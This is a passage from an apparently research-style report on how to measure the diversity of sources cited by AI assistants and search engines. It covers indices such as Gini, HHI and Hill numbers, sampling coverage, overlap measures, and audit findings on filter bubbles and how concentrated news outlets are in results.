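With q = 0, the Hill number is the plain count of sites, 4. As q approaches 1, it approaches 2.56, and with q = 2 it is 1/HHI, or 1.92. A higher q gives more weight to the most-cited sites. The table shows how much the choice of q matters when the assistant cites ten more sites once each.

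| Measure | Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four equal shares | First column plus ten sites with one citation each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Gini index | 0.45 | 0 | 0.74 |
| HHI | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Hill-Shannon diversity | 2.56 | 4 | 3.93 |
| 1/HHI | 1.92 | 4 | 2.32 |

The ten new sites can only widen the range of sources readers see, and every measure except Gini reflects this. Gini rises from 0.45 to 0.74 because the set now includes many sites with tiny shares, so it would be wrong to read the higher Gini as "few sources" here. 1/HHI rises by only 0.4, which makes it poor at detecting whether a safety rule has removed small sites. Hill-Shannon diversity is a reasonable compromise.

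In published audits, too, the ranking of assistants can depend on the measure used. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) reports two measures of concentration for four assistants. Perplexity gave the largest share of its citations to its top 25 sites, 31.6% compared with 29.9% for ChatGPT. By the Gini index, ChatGPT was the most concentrated, at 0.648, and Perplexity was third, at 0.563. Both results are correct, so an auditor who reported only one could name either assistant as the most concentrated.

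### From sites to claims

The same formulas work for claims, once someone has decided which sentences make the same claim. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, automated this step for 155 topics. They collected answers to 200 differently worded prompts on each topic and used a language model to split the text into single claims. Another model put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. Claim diversity is the Hill-Shannon diversity of these groups.

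In an automated check, about 14% of the claims that the software had left out of a group belonged in it. Such errors count one claim as two and inflate the result. The method also counts true and false claims alike, so a false cure for cancer adds one claim, just as a correct ALT range does. Wright and colleagues say that diversity needs to be read alongside factuality and relevance.

Counting claims solves the problem of copied pages, because ten hospital sites that repeat one guideline add only one claim. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold offer another solution, a family of measures that accounts for how similar species are. Treating sites as species and setting q = 2, ten equally cited sites with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair count as about 1.1 sites. However, it is difficult to decide how similar two sites are.

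Source diversity is also a weak guide to what an answer contains. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, ran 200 prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for users in Germany and in the United States, and recorded which items each answer listed. Runs that shared more of their source sites had only slightly more similar answers.

Counting viewpoints takes an extra step, because someone first has to list the positions. BERDS, a benchmark of disputed questions, checks whether the retrieved documents include every position on such a list. In the liver example, a short list would be enough (the limit is right, or it is too high), but people might disagree about which positions to list for a question about immigration.

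### One answer or many

Pooling citations across answers hides how many sites a reader sees in each answer. Suppose two systems each answer four questions. System A cites the same four sites every time, while System B cites one site per answer, a different one each time. If an auditor pools each system's citations, both systems have four equally cited sites, so both get the same score on every measure in the table above.

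Jost gives a formula that separates the two cases. For Hill-Shannon diversity,

diversity within answers × diversity between answers = pooled diversity

Multiplying the two factors gives 4 × 1 = 4 for system A and 1 × 4 = 4 for system B. The factor between answers ranges from 1, when all answers cite the same sites in the same proportions, to the number of answers, when they share no sites. The factor within answers is the exponential of the average of the separate answers' entropies.

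Using entropy without taking its exponential leads to serious mistakes. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. The average entropy of the two places is 85% of the pooled entropy, which makes them look similar. With effective numbers, the ratio is 50%, the lowest possible value for two places. Two assistants with 50 equally common sites each and no overlap would give the same percentages.

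Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, measure repetition between answers directly. They take every pair of different answers, i and j, and average the following quantity:

C = average of |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| ÷ (|Sᵢ| × |Sⱼ|)

Sᵢ is the set of news outlets in answer i, and vertical bars mean the number of outlets in a set. C is the probability that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches an outlet picked at random from another, and 1/C is the effective number of outlets. An effective number of 100 means the answers overlap as much as if the system had drawn its outlets evenly from a pool of 100. For system A, every pair of answers gives 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25, so the effective number is 4. System B never repeats an outlet, so C is zero and the effective number is infinite, which in practice means that four questions are too few to find any repetition.

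Real systems can look similar when diversity is measured within each overview but very different when it is measured across all overviews. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Baidu's AI overviews contained 15.0 different sites on average, not far below the 18.6 for Google's overviews in Chinese and 16.7 in English. Across all overviews, however, Baidu's sources were much more concentrated, with a Gini index of 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google in Chinese and 0.462 in English. Baidu's most-used site had 27.1% of the total.

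Pooling results across searches can move two indices in opposite directions. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, collected results from Google's News tab for 2,298 trending searches. When all searches were pooled, the Gini index rose from an average of 0.32 per search to 0.822, which suggests more concentration, while the HHI fell from 0.09 to 0.005, which suggests less. Pooling brings in thousands of outlets, so two random results are unlikely to share an outlet, which lowers the HHI. But half of those outlets appeared five times or fewer, which raises the Gini.

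Different measures of diversity matter to different people. Someone with a single question about a blood test depends on the diversity of sources within that answer. A small publisher depends on the diversity across all answers pooled together, because that determines whether its site gets any readers. Someone who puts every question to the same assistant for years is also affected by how often the same sources recur between answers.

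Measures of diversity also have to specify whether to count answers without citations. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, found that 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. If a system cites five sites in 18% of its answers and none in the rest, its average is 0.9 sites per answer when all answers are counted, or five when those without citations are excluded. Kerche and colleagues use only answers that cite at least one news outlet, which is sensible for measuring repetition but would not show whether a system had stopped citing anything on sensitive topics.

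### Small samples hide rare sites

All of these figures change with the number of citations an auditor collects. If one assistant draws each citation at random from four sites and another draws from 100, the second is 25 times as diverse. In ten citations from each, an auditor would find an average of 3.8 sites from the first and 9.6 from the second, so the second would look only 2.5 times as diverse. After 100 citations from each, the averages would be 4 and 63, a ratio of about 16. Comparing equal numbers of citations favours the narrower assistant because the auditor soon finds most of its sites but still has many of the wider assistant's left to find.

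The remedy is to compare samples at equal coverage. Coverage is the share of a system's citations that go to sites already in the sample. Wright and colleagues estimate it with a formula from ecology:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ ÷ [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of citations, f₁ is the number of sites cited exactly once and f₂ is the number cited exactly twice. Many sites with a single citation suggest that more remain unseen. If the earlier shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 come from 100 citations, no site appears only once and the estimated coverage is 1. If they come from ten citations (seven, one, one and one), the estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Hill-Shannon diversity is 2.56 in both cases, but in the second about 30% of the assistant's citations probably go to sites the auditor has never seen.

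In the comparison of four sites with 100, the narrow assistant reaches 94% coverage after ten citations, while the wide one needs about 286. The auditor can then expect to have seen 3.8 and 94 sites, so the ratio returns to its true value of 25. For this reason, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in the ecology journal Oikos, recommend comparing samples at equal coverage rather than equal effort.

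When collecting more data is too expensive, researchers discard data to equalize coverage. Wright and colleagues randomly cut claims from each model until all the models matched the one with the lowest coverage. They did not cut their comparison set of ordinary search results, which often had even lower coverage. That lower coverage makes search look less diverse than it is, so any lead search shows over the models is a minimum.

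An auditor can reach high coverage and still miss most of the sites. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* gives an example in which three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of all animals, and 100 other species make up 0.05% each. A sample with only the three common species has 95% coverage but misses 100 of the 103 species. Minority positions are likely to be on similarly rare sites, so an audit that aims to find them needs coverage very close to 100%.

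A small sample can also lower the Gini index, because most sites may appear only once and so have equal shares. Zhang and colleagues recorded about 62,000 citations from Grok and more than a million from Copilot, and they suspect that low citation counts partly explain the low Gini values they found for Grok and Gemini. To test whether a gap between two systems could be due to chance, they redrew the set of queries at random 1,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Redrawing whole queries is better than redrawing single citations, because citations in the same answer are related.

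### Overlap between systems

Two assistants can be equally diverse and still use different parts of the web. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of sites that both cite divided by the number that either cites:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| ÷ |X ∪ Y|

The Jaccard index, J, has a maximum of 1, but lists of unequal length cannot reach it. If a results page shows ten sites and an assistant cites only three of them, J is 0.3, which looks like disagreement even though every cited site is on the page. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a paper from a company that monitors citations in AI answers, therefore adds a second measure, containment, which divides the number of shared sites by the length of the shorter list. In this example, containment is 1.

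Tannenbaum also compares the overlap with what chance would produce. Suppose four assistants cite 20 different pages in total, and two of them cite five pages each. If those two had picked at random from the 20, their Jaccard index would average about 0.15. An observed value near 0.15 would not be evidence of a shared preference. The measured overlap also depends on whether pages or sites are compared. In Tannenbaum's test of 15 prompts, the average overlap between assistants was 0.008 for exact pages and 0.027 for sites.

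A fair comparison also requires knowing how well each system agrees with itself. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated identical prompts within 24 hours and found an average Jaccard index for sources of only 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. The figure was 0.23 for ChatGPT and 0.51 for Gemini. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues correct for this with what they call an engine penalty:

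penalty = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA and s_BB are the average similarities between two runs of the same system, and s_AB is the similarity between the two systems. If ChatGPT and Gemini had an overlap of 0.35, the penalty would be about 0.02, based on Schulte and colleagues' figures. Switching between them would then change the sources barely more than asking the same system again.

Jaccard ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account by comparing the top result, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, with decreasing weight:

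RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of the top d results that the lists have in common, and p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight falls. Schulte and colleagues use p = 0.9 and stop at the end of the shorter list, so two identical lists of five sites score only 0.41. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use p = 0.7 and extrapolate beyond the end, so identical lists score 1. The RBO values in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

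### Position, novelty and targets

Readers look mostly at the top of a results page, so a site in first place has more influence than one in tenth. Hernandes and Corsi give position k a weight of p^(k−1). They wanted the top three results to have 55% of the weight, in line with click data, so they solved p + p² + p³ = 0.55, which gives p ≈ 0.37. But with that value the top result has about 63% of the total weight and the top three have about 95%. On a long list, a value near 0.77 would have given the top three 55%. The weights raised the pooled Gini index from 0.822 to 0.919, and the steep decline in weights probably accounts for part of the increase. The right weights for AI answers are even less clear because, as Tannenbaum points out, a citation's position may mean different things in different products.

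Other measures give a ranking a higher score when its documents add something new. The best known is alpha-nDCG. Someone first lists the subtopics of a question and marks which documents cover each one. A document gets 1 point for a subtopic that no earlier document covered. Each earlier document that covered the subtopic multiplies the credit by (1 − α), so with α = 0.5 the second document to cover it gets 0.5 and the third gets 0.25. The measure then divides the points at position k by log₂(k + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the best possible order.

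Suppose four hospital pages defend the ALT limit, the specialist's article disputes it, and the reader sees four results. The best ranking puts the article second and scores 1. Putting it fourth lowers the score to 0.94. Leaving it out still scores 0.75, even though the reader then sees only one of the two positions. The measure is useful for comparing rankings, but it needs to be reported with a count of the missing positions.

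Another method compares results with a target distribution. If seven of ten results accept the ALT limit and the target is an even split, acceptance is 20 percentage points too high. If the target is instead the opinion of liver specialists, and 85% of them accept the limit, acceptance is 15 points too low. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, chose an even split for 57 controversial topics. They argue that many such questions have no answer based on scientific facts, and that labelling enough documents to establish the true proportions would cost too much. No formula can determine whether an even split is fair, because that is a question of values.

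Gezici and colleagues also found that earlier measures of this kind fail on short lists. One measures the gap between the target and actual share in the top ten, the top 20 and so on, giving earlier gaps more weight, but a page of ten links has only one such step. Measuring after every result does not solve this, because the top result alone is always 50 points from an even split, whichever side it supports. They therefore based their own measures on standard scores for ranked lists and treated both sides the same way.

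### What site labels leave out

Auditors usually measure political balance or credibility at scale by labeling whole sites. Many use Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose reviewers rate mainly news outlets for political leaning and factual accuracy. Most cited sites have no rating. Zhang and colleagues found ratings for 29% of the sites that ChatGPT cited, 16% to 20% of those cited by the other assistants, 18% of Google's and 9% of Bing's. Average leanings for ChatGPT and Bing are therefore based on very different shares of the sites each system shows.

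A few sites can also dominate the labelled part. Wikipedia made up 32% of the site appearances in Zhang and colleagues' credibility scores, so those scores largely reflect how often a system cites Wikipedia. Bing scored highest, mainly because it linked to Cambridge University Press's site and to bing.com itself. About half of the MBFC ratings were only categories, such as "high", so the researchers used the average score for each category instead.

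Hernandes and Corsi used GPT-4o to fill gaps in MBFC's ratings. MBFC had rated 951 of their 3,082 British and American outlets, and GPT-4o rated 307 more. Together these ratings covered 40.8% of the outlets, which accounted for 72% of the results. The unrated outlets were therefore mostly small ones, which a preference for authority is likely to remove, and an audit like this could miss the loss of hundreds of them. Brazil had so few rated outlets that the researchers left it out of the political analysis. Filling gaps with a language model is cheap, but in an audit of AI assistants it would mean trusting one model to judge the sources another chose.

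Even a complete set of source labels would not show a particular page's position. A conservative newspaper can publish a column in favour of legal abortion, and a hospital's site can host an article by the specialist who disputes the hospital's ALT limit. Gezici and colleagues avoided this problem by paying people to read each document and record whether it was for or against the proposition in the query.

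Gezici and colleagues also show that a page's stance differs from its ideology. In the United States, support for legal abortion is usually liberal and support for the Cuba embargo usually conservative. Suppose a search engine returns equal numbers of pages on the two topics, and all of them support legal abortion or oppose the embargo. The average stance is balanced, although every page is liberal. Gezici and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own data, with no significant stance bias on Google or Bing but a significant ideological bias.

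### What an audit should report

No single number covers all of this. An audit of how safety rules affect diversity would need to report at least the following, separately for each system:

- the share of answers with no citations, and the number of sites in the others
- Hill-Shannon diversity within answers and across all answers, at equal coverage, with the coverage stated
- the share of citations that goes to the most-cited sites
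- overlap with other systems, next to the overlap between repeated runs of the same system
- the number of distinct claims and of positions, based on the text of the answers and the cited pages
- the share of citations that have a label, wherever the audit uses labels for leaning or credibility

Repeated runs add to the cost of an audit. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least eight per prompt for tracking sources, based on how often individual sources appear. However, more runs cannot make up for a poor choice of prompts. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, differences between prompts explained about two thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, system and country together explained less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves gave more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, one of which consists of real conversations with chatbots.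 An audit that uses only the researchers' own prompts may therefore make the systems look more consistent than they are for the public.

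## Did ordinary search engines create filter bubbles, or show everyone the same few outlets?

Auditors were measuring the diversity of ordinary search results long before AI assistants began to cite web pages. For much of that time, the main worry was the filter bubble, a term the activist and writer Eli Pariser introduced in a 2011 book. Search engines and social networks adapt what they show to each person's past behaviour. Pariser argued that this could create a feedback loop, in which people click on views they already hold, the software shows them more of the same, and opposing views gradually disappear. If this is right, two people who type the same query should get different results, and each person's results should lean towards their existing beliefs.

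Ranking by authority should instead show a conservative in Dallas and a liberal in Los Angeles the same few large outlets, because a site's reputation and links don't depend on who is searching. Both would still lose some diversity of sources, but they would notice it only over many searches, as the same outlets kept appearing.

A search engine could also create filter bubbles and favor a few outlets at the same time, for example by showing conservatives the same three outlets on every topic and liberals a different three. Auditors therefore have to measure separately how much results differ between people and how evenly those results are spread across outlets.

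### How auditors test for each

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms, 25 of them on search, and sorted them by method. In a direct scrape, software sends queries and saves the results. In a sock-puppet audit, programs imitate users, for example by searching from chosen cities. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers pay real people to run the queries.

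Auditors usually scrape search results with a clean browser that has no account, history or cookies. This works well for measuring concentration, because the results don't depend on one person's habits. But it can't detect a filter bubble, since the search engine has no past behaviour to adapt to. Testing for bubbles requires real people who run the same queries from their own accounts. Those queries are still artificial, so some researchers instead ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what they see and click in everyday life. These records are realistic, but everyone types different queries, which makes it harder to separate the search engine's effect from the user's choices.

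Results also vary when nothing about the person changes. Search engines test different rankings on random groups of users, and one search can affect the next for about ten minutes. Hernandes and Corsi searched for "best pizza places" from Cambridge, England, after searching for train tickets to Manchester. A Manchester result appeared, even in an incognito window, and was gone ten minutes later. They found no such effect in Google's News tab, which they were auditing. An auditor who compares two people's results at different times can mistake this variation for personalisation, so better audits run matched queries at the same time.

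### Do people get different results for the same query?

In an early audit in 2013, Hannak and colleagues found that Google's personalisation changed an average of 11.7% of results. Results varied with location and whether the user was logged in to an account, but not with past searches and browsing, which the filter-bubble hypothesis depends on.

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used a tighter design. They recruited 187 Americans in the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. An extension opened a normal window and an incognito window on each person's computer and ran the same queries in both, up to 105 per person. These were 21 political terms, such as "Trump inauguration" and "China", and the four suggestions that Google offered for each. The normal window had the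 person's cookies, logins and search history, while the incognito window did not. For each pair of results pages,

personalisation = 1 − RBO

where RBO is the rank-biased overlap between the two lists, so 0 means they are identical.

Personalisation was relatively low. It was 19.3% higher for people logged in to Google, but did not differ significantly between Democrats, Republicans and others. It was highest among people whose opinion of Trump was only slightly positive or slightly negative, whereas a filter bubble would be expected to be strongest among people with strong opinions. The measure counts every difference between the windows, including random ones, so it probably overstates the effect of personal data. Both windows were in the same place, so the study could not measure the effect of location.

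Nechushtai, Zamith and Lewis (2023), in *More of the Same?*, compared the results that different people saw. In May 2019 they paid 1,598 Americans to sign in to their own accounts and search Google, Google News, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Each person used one of four terms ("immigration", "state Republicans", "Trump" or "crime") and submitted the top three links from each platform. The researchers then listed the four sources that reached the most people in each political group. They called the results highly homogeneous if at least three of the four sources were the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives.

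All five platforms met this standard for all four terms. When people searched Google News for "immigration", for example, 93.8% of liberals and 85.2% of conservatives saw a link to the New York Times. The gap is real but small, and the researchers found no pattern in such gaps. Results were nearly as similar across regions. The main exception was Google's search results for "state Republicans", which linked to the party website for each person's own state.

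The threshold is fairly lenient. A source that 90% of liberals and 45% of conservatives saw could still count as shared if it was in both groups' top four. The sample had only about 230 conservatives, about 60 per search term, and nobody recorded anything below the third link, where results may vary more. Still, the published percentages for the two groups are much closer than the threshold requires. It is hard to see how signed-in liberals and conservatives could have had such similar top results if Google had been creating political bubbles in 2019.

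The 2013 finding that browsing history has no effect on search results may no longer hold, at least for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo on such queries and found that browsing history led to significant differences in results on Google and DuckDuckGo, which both claim to limit this kind of personalisation. The differences were smallest on Yahoo, which openly acknowledges personalising more. These differences create a filter bubble only if they bring each person's results closer to that person's own views.

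#### The query can do the sorting

People can also get different results because they search for different things. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh et al., 2025) reports an audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US elections. Programs with cleared cookies ran searches from several states, monthly from June to October and then daily around the vote. They collected 305,901 results. Some queries were neutral, such as "elections united states", and others named Democratic or Republican candidates.

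Queries about Republicans brought up more right-leaning news outlets. In the monthly searches, the odds that a news result came from a right-leaning outlet were 1.66 times as high for these queries as for neutral ones in Google's ordinary results, and 3.13 times as high in the news box Google added to the page. On Bing, left-leaning outlets made up about 61% of news results for queries about Democrats and 53% for those about Republicans. Location mattered much less, and the researchers found no evidence that left-leaning outlets were more common in searches from Los Angeles than from Dallas.

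Anyone who searched for "jd vance" would have received this mix, whatever their politics. But if Republicans search for Republican candidates more often, they will see more right-leaning outlets even without personalisation. This resembles a filter bubble, and a search engine could not remove it by ignoring people's histories.

### What people see and what they choose

Matched queries cannot show how much this matters in everyday use, but browsing records can help. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues recorded the Google results that volunteers saw during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons, which ones they clicked on, and the sites they visited anywhere on the web. The preprint covers the results shown to 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The version published in Nature in 2023 used data from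 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University.

Each news site had a partisanship score from −1 to 1, depending on whether Democrats or Republicans shared it more on Twitter. The table gives the difference in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
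| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

A difference of 0.037 is only slightly larger than the one between the Washington Post and the New York Times on this scale. The 2020 difference for all visits equals the one between Fox News and Breitbart. In both years, therefore, people chose more partisan news than Google showed them.

Much of the small difference in what they saw came from their age and their queries. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the wording of the searches. Google may still have contributed to the difference, because it suggests queries based partly on a person's search and browsing history, and some of the wording may have come from those suggestions.

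Unreliable news sites appeared on only 2.05% of results pages in 2018 and 0.72% in 2020. Strong Republicans generally clicked on and visited more of these sites than strong Democrats did, but their search results did not contain more of them.

#### Does Google widen people's reading?

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (Ulloa and Kacperski, 2022) found that Google broadened the range of news people read in Germany. The study used the desktop browsing records of 280 people over about two months in 2021 to compare news visits that came through Google Search with visits made without Google.

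People's own news habits were very narrow. On average, each person's three most-visited news sites received 87.9% of the visits they made without Google, while the three sites that Google showed each person most often made up 56.1% of the news links in their search results. These figures are not fully comparable, because one counts visits and the other counts links shown. Clicks are better evidence: Google Search led to only about 4.5 extra visits per person, but added an average of 2.88 news sites to the 8.89 that each person visited independently. Well over half of those extra visits therefore went to a site that the person had not otherwise used during the study.

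The real effect is probably smaller. Ulloa and Kacperski left out searches that named a news outlet and results pages with articles from fewer than two outlets. This made sense for studying how people choose between outlets, but people are most likely to go straight to a familiar site in these searches.

They also measured the political mix of each outlet's audience by calculating the variance in where its visitors placed themselves on a left-right scale of about ten points. If half of an outlet's readers are at 2 and half at 8, the variance is 9, and if all of them are at 5, it is 0. The average variance was 2.92 for visits without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search, so the audiences that reached outlets through Google were modestly more mixed.

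An outlet's audience can become more varied without each person's reading becoming more varied. Google can also widen each person's reading while making different people's reading more alike. Suppose four people each read a different outlet. If a search engine then sends them all to the same three outlets, each person reads three outlets instead of one, but the group reads three instead of four. None of these studies measured both effects on the same people, but the evidence on concentration suggests that Google has roughly this effect.

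### How few outlets get most of the results?

Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, studied Top Stories, the box of news articles that often appears at the top of Google's results. During November 2017, they used a clean browser to run 188 queries about current news, such as "tax reform" and "rex tillerson" (then the US secretary of state). They repeated each query every minute for 24 hours and noted the three articles in the box, recording more than 900,000 article appearances in total.

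The results included 678 outlets, but the top fifth accounted for 86% of appearances. Twenty outlets accounted for just over half, and CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together accounted for 23%. CNN appeared for 106 of the 188 queries, while 313 outlets, many of them local, appeared for only one.

The average query brought up 19 outlets over the day, though 30% of queries brought up ten or fewer. For "rex tillerson", Google showed articles from 38 outlets, but the New York Times and CNN together made up 75% of the appearances.

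A small share of outlets also supplied much of the news in other countries and in Google's News tab. In Hernandes and Corsi's 2024 audit of the tab in Brazil, the UK and the US, no outlet appeared more than once in the results for 40% of queries, but 2.1% of the 4,296 outlets supplied half of the results across all searches. The ten most frequent outlets supplied 36% of the results in the UK, 29% in Brazil and 21% in the US.

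These percentages are only roughly comparable. Top Stories had three places and the News tab has many more, so a lower share for the top ten in 2024 is not evidence that Google became more diverse. The share of the top fifth also depends on how many rare sites a study collects. In their 2017 data, Robertson and colleagues found that the top fifth of sites had 96.1% of appearances, but they counted all kinds of site, including Wikipedia and Twitter. The studies all found that a few sites appear often and a very large number appear rarely. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of searches during the 2020 US elections, cites similar findings for Google's main results and video search, and for Germany and the Netherlands.

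The favoured outlets differ between platforms. Nechushtai and colleagues found mostly large national newspapers and broadcasters on Google News and in Top Stories, and television networks on YouTube. Google's ordinary results gave more space to Wikipedia and official websites, while Twitter favoured individual journalists with large followings. Local news outlets rarely did well on any of the five. Switching platforms could therefore widen the mix of sources a person sees more than a change in their politics would.

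#### Do the favoured outlets lean one way?

Several American audits have found more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets in search results. In Top Stories in 2017, 62% of appearances came from outlets that liberals shared more than conservatives did on Facebook, and 11% came from outlets that conservatives shared more. The rest were unrated. Before the 2024 elections, about half of the news results that Makhortykh and colleagues collected came from outlets that leaned at least slightly left, and between 15% and 35% came from outlets that leaned right. Of the ten most frequent news outlets, only Fox News leaned right.

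In Nechushtai and colleagues' 2019 audit, however, Fox News appeared nearly as often as the New York Times and the Washington Post, although it had hardly featured in a similar test of Google News in 2016. An audit of first-page search results for every candidate for federal office in 2018 found no evidence of bias for or against either party (Stanford University, *Search results not biased along party lines, Stanford scholars find*, 2019). The partisan lean of results thus depends on the queries, the part of the page and the year.

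Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that search engines may have downgraded prominent right-leaning outlets as less reliable after controversies over the outlets' coverage of the 2020 election. That would be an effect of safety-weighted ranking, but auditors cannot rule out other causes from search results alone. Labels for outlets also do not show whether the articles favoured one candidate.

### Concentrated compared with what?

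The search engine may not be the reason a few outlets appear most often in its results. Large outlets publish far more articles, so even a random sample of articles would include them more often. People may also want large outlets and click on them. To attribute the pattern to the ranking, an auditor needs a baseline that shows what the results would have looked like otherwise, and the studies used very different baselines.

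| Study | Data from | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | 2017 | The same person's incognito window |
| Trielli and Diakopoulos | 2017 | Published articles on the same topics, for political lean only |
| Robertson and colleagues | 2018 and 2020 | News sites the same people clicked on and visited |
| Nechushtai and colleagues | 2019 | Participants with other politics or in other regions |
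| Ulloa and Kacperski | 2021 | News visits made without Google |
| Hernandes and Corsi | 2024 | Published articles on the same topics |
| Makhortykh and colleagues | 2024 | Other queries, places and dates |

Only two of these baselines account for how much outlets publish. Trielli and Diakopoulos took theirs from GDELT, a database that monitors news around the world. For the same queries and dates, GDELT contained 2.2 times as many articles from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones, while Top Stories showed 3.2 times as many. So most of the lean was already present in what outlets published, and Google added to it.

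The same figures offer a rough test of concentration. The political ratings covered only the 500 news sites shared most on Facebook, so having a rating is a sign of popularity. Rated outlets published about 16% of the articles in GDELT but 68% of those in Top Stories, a difference too large for publishing volume alone to explain. Part of the gap reflects relevance, because GDELT includes many foreign outlets that an American search would reasonably leave out, but relevance seems unlikely to account for all of it.

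Hernandes and Corsi tested the effect of publishing volume with Media Cloud, another database of news articles. Each extra article on a topic made an outlet 10.4% more likely to appear in Google's results for that topic. The objection is therefore partly right, and this effect gives outlets a reason to publish several articles where one would do. But volume explained very little of the variation in which outlets appeared. Veja, Brazil's most important weekly magazine, appeared for 27 queries but was missing from the results for at least 19 other topics it had covered.

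New articles also do better. Articles less than a day old made up 83.5% of appearances in Top Stories. In the 2024 data, the average article in first place was about 13 hours old, versus 17 hours in sixth place or below. Favoring recent articles helps large newsrooms that can update a story all day, although Hernandes and Corsi found that some less popular outlets also gained space by publishing quickly.

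Demand is harder to test, because search engines help to create it. CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019), an account of the Top Stories audit by Diakopoulos, estimates that an hour in the middle position of the box would bring an article 15.5% more visits from Google, and that Top Stories as a whole may have raised CNN's traffic from Google by about 24%. If Google then treats CNN's popularity as a reason to rank it highly, part of the demand results from earlier rankings. Diakopoulos also says that the audit cannot explain why some outlets dominate. Comparing results before and after a change to the ranking rules would come closer to testing the role of demand.

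Whether ordinary search looks narrow can depend on the baseline. It is wide compared with most people's own reading habits in Germany, but much narrower than everything that outlets publish. Kerche and colleagues found in 2026 that, in Latin America, search engines used more local and more diverse news than language models did.

Nearly all of this evidence is about news and politics, so we can learn little from it about searches on liver tests, but it does give a reason for caution about favoring established outlets. Hernandes and Corsi found that the outlets appearing most often in Google's News tab in the UK and the US had higher scores for information quality than the rest. When they accounted for each site's popularity, measured by links to it, higher-quality outlets no longer appeared more often. The Daily Mail, with a quality score of 0.38, was the second most frequent outlet in the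 British results, ahead of the Guardian (0.75) and Sky News (0.87). The News tab seems to have shown higher-quality outlets more often mostly because they were popular.

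## Do AI assistants cite a narrower range of sites than ordinary search?

In 2025, an AI answer usually cited fewer sites than a page of ordinary search results listed. Across thousands of questions, however, the assistants' citations were no more concentrated on a few sites than Google's and Bing's links were, and many went to sites that were on neither search engine's first page. By mid-2026, some assistants cited more than ten pages per answer, the number of links on a classic results page. The most consistent difference is that AI answers link to forums and social media much less than ordinary search does.

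### Fewer sites in each answer

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, in July and August 2025. They sent 55,936 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot Search, and compared the citations with the first page of results on Google and Bing. About 13,100 of the queries were trending keywords from Google and X, about 40,500 were related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 were controversial questions from the question-and-answer site Quora.

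On average, AI answers cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, while ordinary search showed 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites. If these averages include answers without citations, which were common for Grok and Gemini, those answers account for part of the gap.

Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the assistants' citations were no more concentrated than those of ordinary search, but don't clearly show that they were less concentrated. When the citations from all queries were pooled, every assistant had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, which indicates less concentration. In a significance test, however, only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both search engines, and these two had the fewest citations, which can lower the index by itself. ChatGPT was less concentrated than Google but not measurably different from Bing. AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity did not differ measurably from either.

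Of all the sites in the data, 37% appeared only in AI results, 38% appeared in both AI results and ordinary search, and the remaining quarter appeared only in ordinary search. This comparison favours the assistants because it includes six of them but only two search engines, and six systems of any kind would find more sites than two systems would. Copilot supplied almost half of the AI citations.

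Comparing results for the same query avoids this problem. On average, Perplexity's citations included 41% of the sites on Google's first page, while no other pairing of an assistant with a search engine exceeded 18%. An assistant that cited 3.4 sites, all from a page with 7.3, would reach only about 47%, so Perplexity seems to have stayed close to Google's results, while the others did not. First place accounted for 15% of the sites assistants shared with Google and 23% of those they shared with Bing, compared with 10% if the shared sites had been spread evenly over ten places.

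### Beyond the first page

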